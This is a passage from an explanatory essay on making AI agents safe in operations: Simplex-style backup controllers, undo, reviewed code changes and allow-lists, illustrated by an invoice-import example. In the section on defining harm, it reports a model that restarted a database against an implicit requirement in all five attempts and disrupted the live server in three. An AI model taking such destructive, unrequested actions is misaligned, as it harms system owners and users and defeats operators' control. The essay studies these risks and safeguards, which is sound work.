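The rule depends on what the severity measure includes. In the invoice job, forty net sums in the ledger would raise no alert and break no service guarantee, so the measured severity would stay the same and the system would keep them. It could reverse the entries if somebody noticed the mistake, but it couldn't reverse a payment that a supplier had already received. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved eight problems by restarting failed components, because the injected faults disappeared after a restart. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work for real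 faults that persist.

### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance is older than language-model agents. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the system until a monitor detects danger, and then a simple, verified controller takes over. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed the design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running.

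*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling it up. This doesn't get the aircraft to its destination, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a backup need not have the same capabilities as the complex controller. The backup can therefore be simple enough to verify, while the complex controller can act freely as long as its behaviour passes the monitor's safety check.

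Deciding when to switch is the main difficulty, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a study of autonomous vehicles. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres a second, the backup manoeuvre needs 300 metres of height, and the monitor checks once a second. The monitor has to switch below 400 metres, because by the next check the aircraft may be too low for the manoeuvre. Switching much earlier would interrupt safe flight. The study's monitor calculates every position the vehicle could reach in the near future and switches if any of them overlaps an obstacle.

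The backup controller doesn't always need to be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation, so safety depends even more on those checks. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

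For the invoice agent, the backup could be a few lines of code that stop the import and alert the engineer. Like the pull-up manoeuvre, this works only if it starts early enough, before the first entry. But checking whether the agent has chosen the right field is harder than measuring height above the ground. A monitor could compare each sum with the supplier's earlier invoices and stop the import if the difference was too large, but a supplier's invoices may easily vary by more than the gap between net and gross.

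### Repair outside the live system

An agent can also help after the system has stopped. When the "amount" field disappears, the old import stops and leaves the ledger unchanged. The company could then start a coding agent in a separate workspace containing the program's code, the error message and the supplier's saved response. The agent can change the code there freely, but it can't reach the ledger or deploy the new code.

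The agent finds the two new fields and drafts a change that replaces "amount" with "gross_amount". It adds a test based on the saved response and asks whether the ledger needs sums with or without tax. The engineer answers, reads the change, runs the tests and approves the change. The new line then runs every night as ordinary code. Variation in the model's output affects only the draft, and an auditor can trace every later entry to the same line.

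If the import uses durable execution, it may be able to resume where it stopped. DBOS recommends copying the saved steps up to the faulty one, correcting that step, and restarting the run from there. The new code must still match the saved steps. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) explains that an incompatible edit either makes the resumed run fail or needs a marker to distinguish the versions. In the invoice job, the edited line comes after the step that fetched the invoices, so the import can reuse the saved response.

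The drawback of this design is the delay, which a good coding agent can shorten. If a drafted change cuts the engineer's work from two hours to half an hour, stopping costs $50 instead of $200. A live agent that always picks a field is then the better policy only if it is wrong less than 4% of the time, instead of 15%. A more capable model therefore makes stopping cheaper and live recovery more reliable.

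The review can fail too. If the engineer approves the net field without checking what the ledger needs, every night's entries will be wrong until somebody notices. At least the mistake is in a single line that she can find and correct. People also review less carefully when they have too much to review, and a company with hundreds of format changes a week might start approving them automatically. The design doesn't help a system that can't wait for review, such as a rocket in flight.

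*Good to Go* (2026) describes a system that produces fixed behaviour without a reviewer. It records the tool calls from an agent's first run, checks that it can safely repeat them, and replays them as a fixed sequence. All 100 replays used the same sequence of tools. If a replay fails, however, the system hands the task back to the agent. The invoice import would be deterministic on ordinary nights, but an agent would improvise on the night the missing field broke the sequence.

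### Somebody has to define the harm

All these designs depend on people deciding in advance what the agent must not do or what it can't reverse:

| Design | What people must specify | What a gap could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Which steps must not happen twice | Duplicate entries after a crash |
| Separate program applies changes | Which effects the rehearsal checks | A slowdown on a server that nobody checked |
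| Undo | What counts as worse, and how to reverse each action | Wrong sums that raise no alert |
| Simple controller in reserve | Where safe operation ends | A wrong sum within the usual range |
| Reviewed code change | What the agent's workspace can reach | Damage through a live password left in a file |

In one of PostgresAI's tasks, the requirement not to restart the database was implicit. Claude Fable 5.2, which tied for the highest overall score, violated that requirement in all five attempts. Three attempts disrupted the live main server. The other two stopped during rehearsal only because the change happened to exceed a threshold that the model itself had set.

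Engineers can make omissions less dangerous by having the system refuse every action that nobody has classified. STRATUS refuses commands that have no undo, and Bindschaedler's agents can't express an action outside their list. If engineers forget a useful action, a recovery that needs it fails, but the agent can't use that action to do damage.

Limiting an agent to a list of permitted actions doesn't help when a permitted action is wrong in the circumstances. In Bindschaedler's simulation, agents limited to the seven permitted actions still did harm in nearly a quarter of incidents. He also notes that a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it. The invoice import has to be allowed to write to the ledger, so a list of actions can't keep the wrong sums out. Conditions on what it writes, like those in ARGUS, can be more precise, but somebody has to specify them too.

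### Whether limits defeat the purpose

Companies use agents because engineers can't foresee every fault, so requiring engineers to list every permitted response seems to defeat the purpose. Bindschaedler acknowledges that his design gives up flexibility. An agent limited to his seven actions can restart a service or reduce its load, but it can't repair a damaged database record.

Some limits nevertheless make agents more successful. In the STRATUS experiment, undo let the agents try repairs that would otherwise have been too risky, and they solved nine problems instead of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small pilot with agents that configure computer networks, found that agents completed more tasks when they could call tested procedures instead of issuing low-level commands. The rate of damage to other network users didn't change. The agents tended to abandon a task rather than damage anything,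 and the network kept its users separate.

These tests don't show how many useful recoveries the limits would prevent in normal operation. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, found only one study of agent applications in production, not counting agents that operate cloud systems. Most of the evidence for the safeguards it reviews comes from code repositories and test environments.

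Engineers can reduce the conflict by limiting what an agent changes more tightly than what it reads. The invoice agent could search the supplier's documentation, try a renamed setting or find a new address, but it could write to the ledger only through a program that checks each entry. All three recoveries that GitHub Next describes would remain possible, because each concerns how the agent gets the data. However, the new address might hold test invoices, which would have new numbers and plausible sums, so the program would also have to check where each invoice came from.
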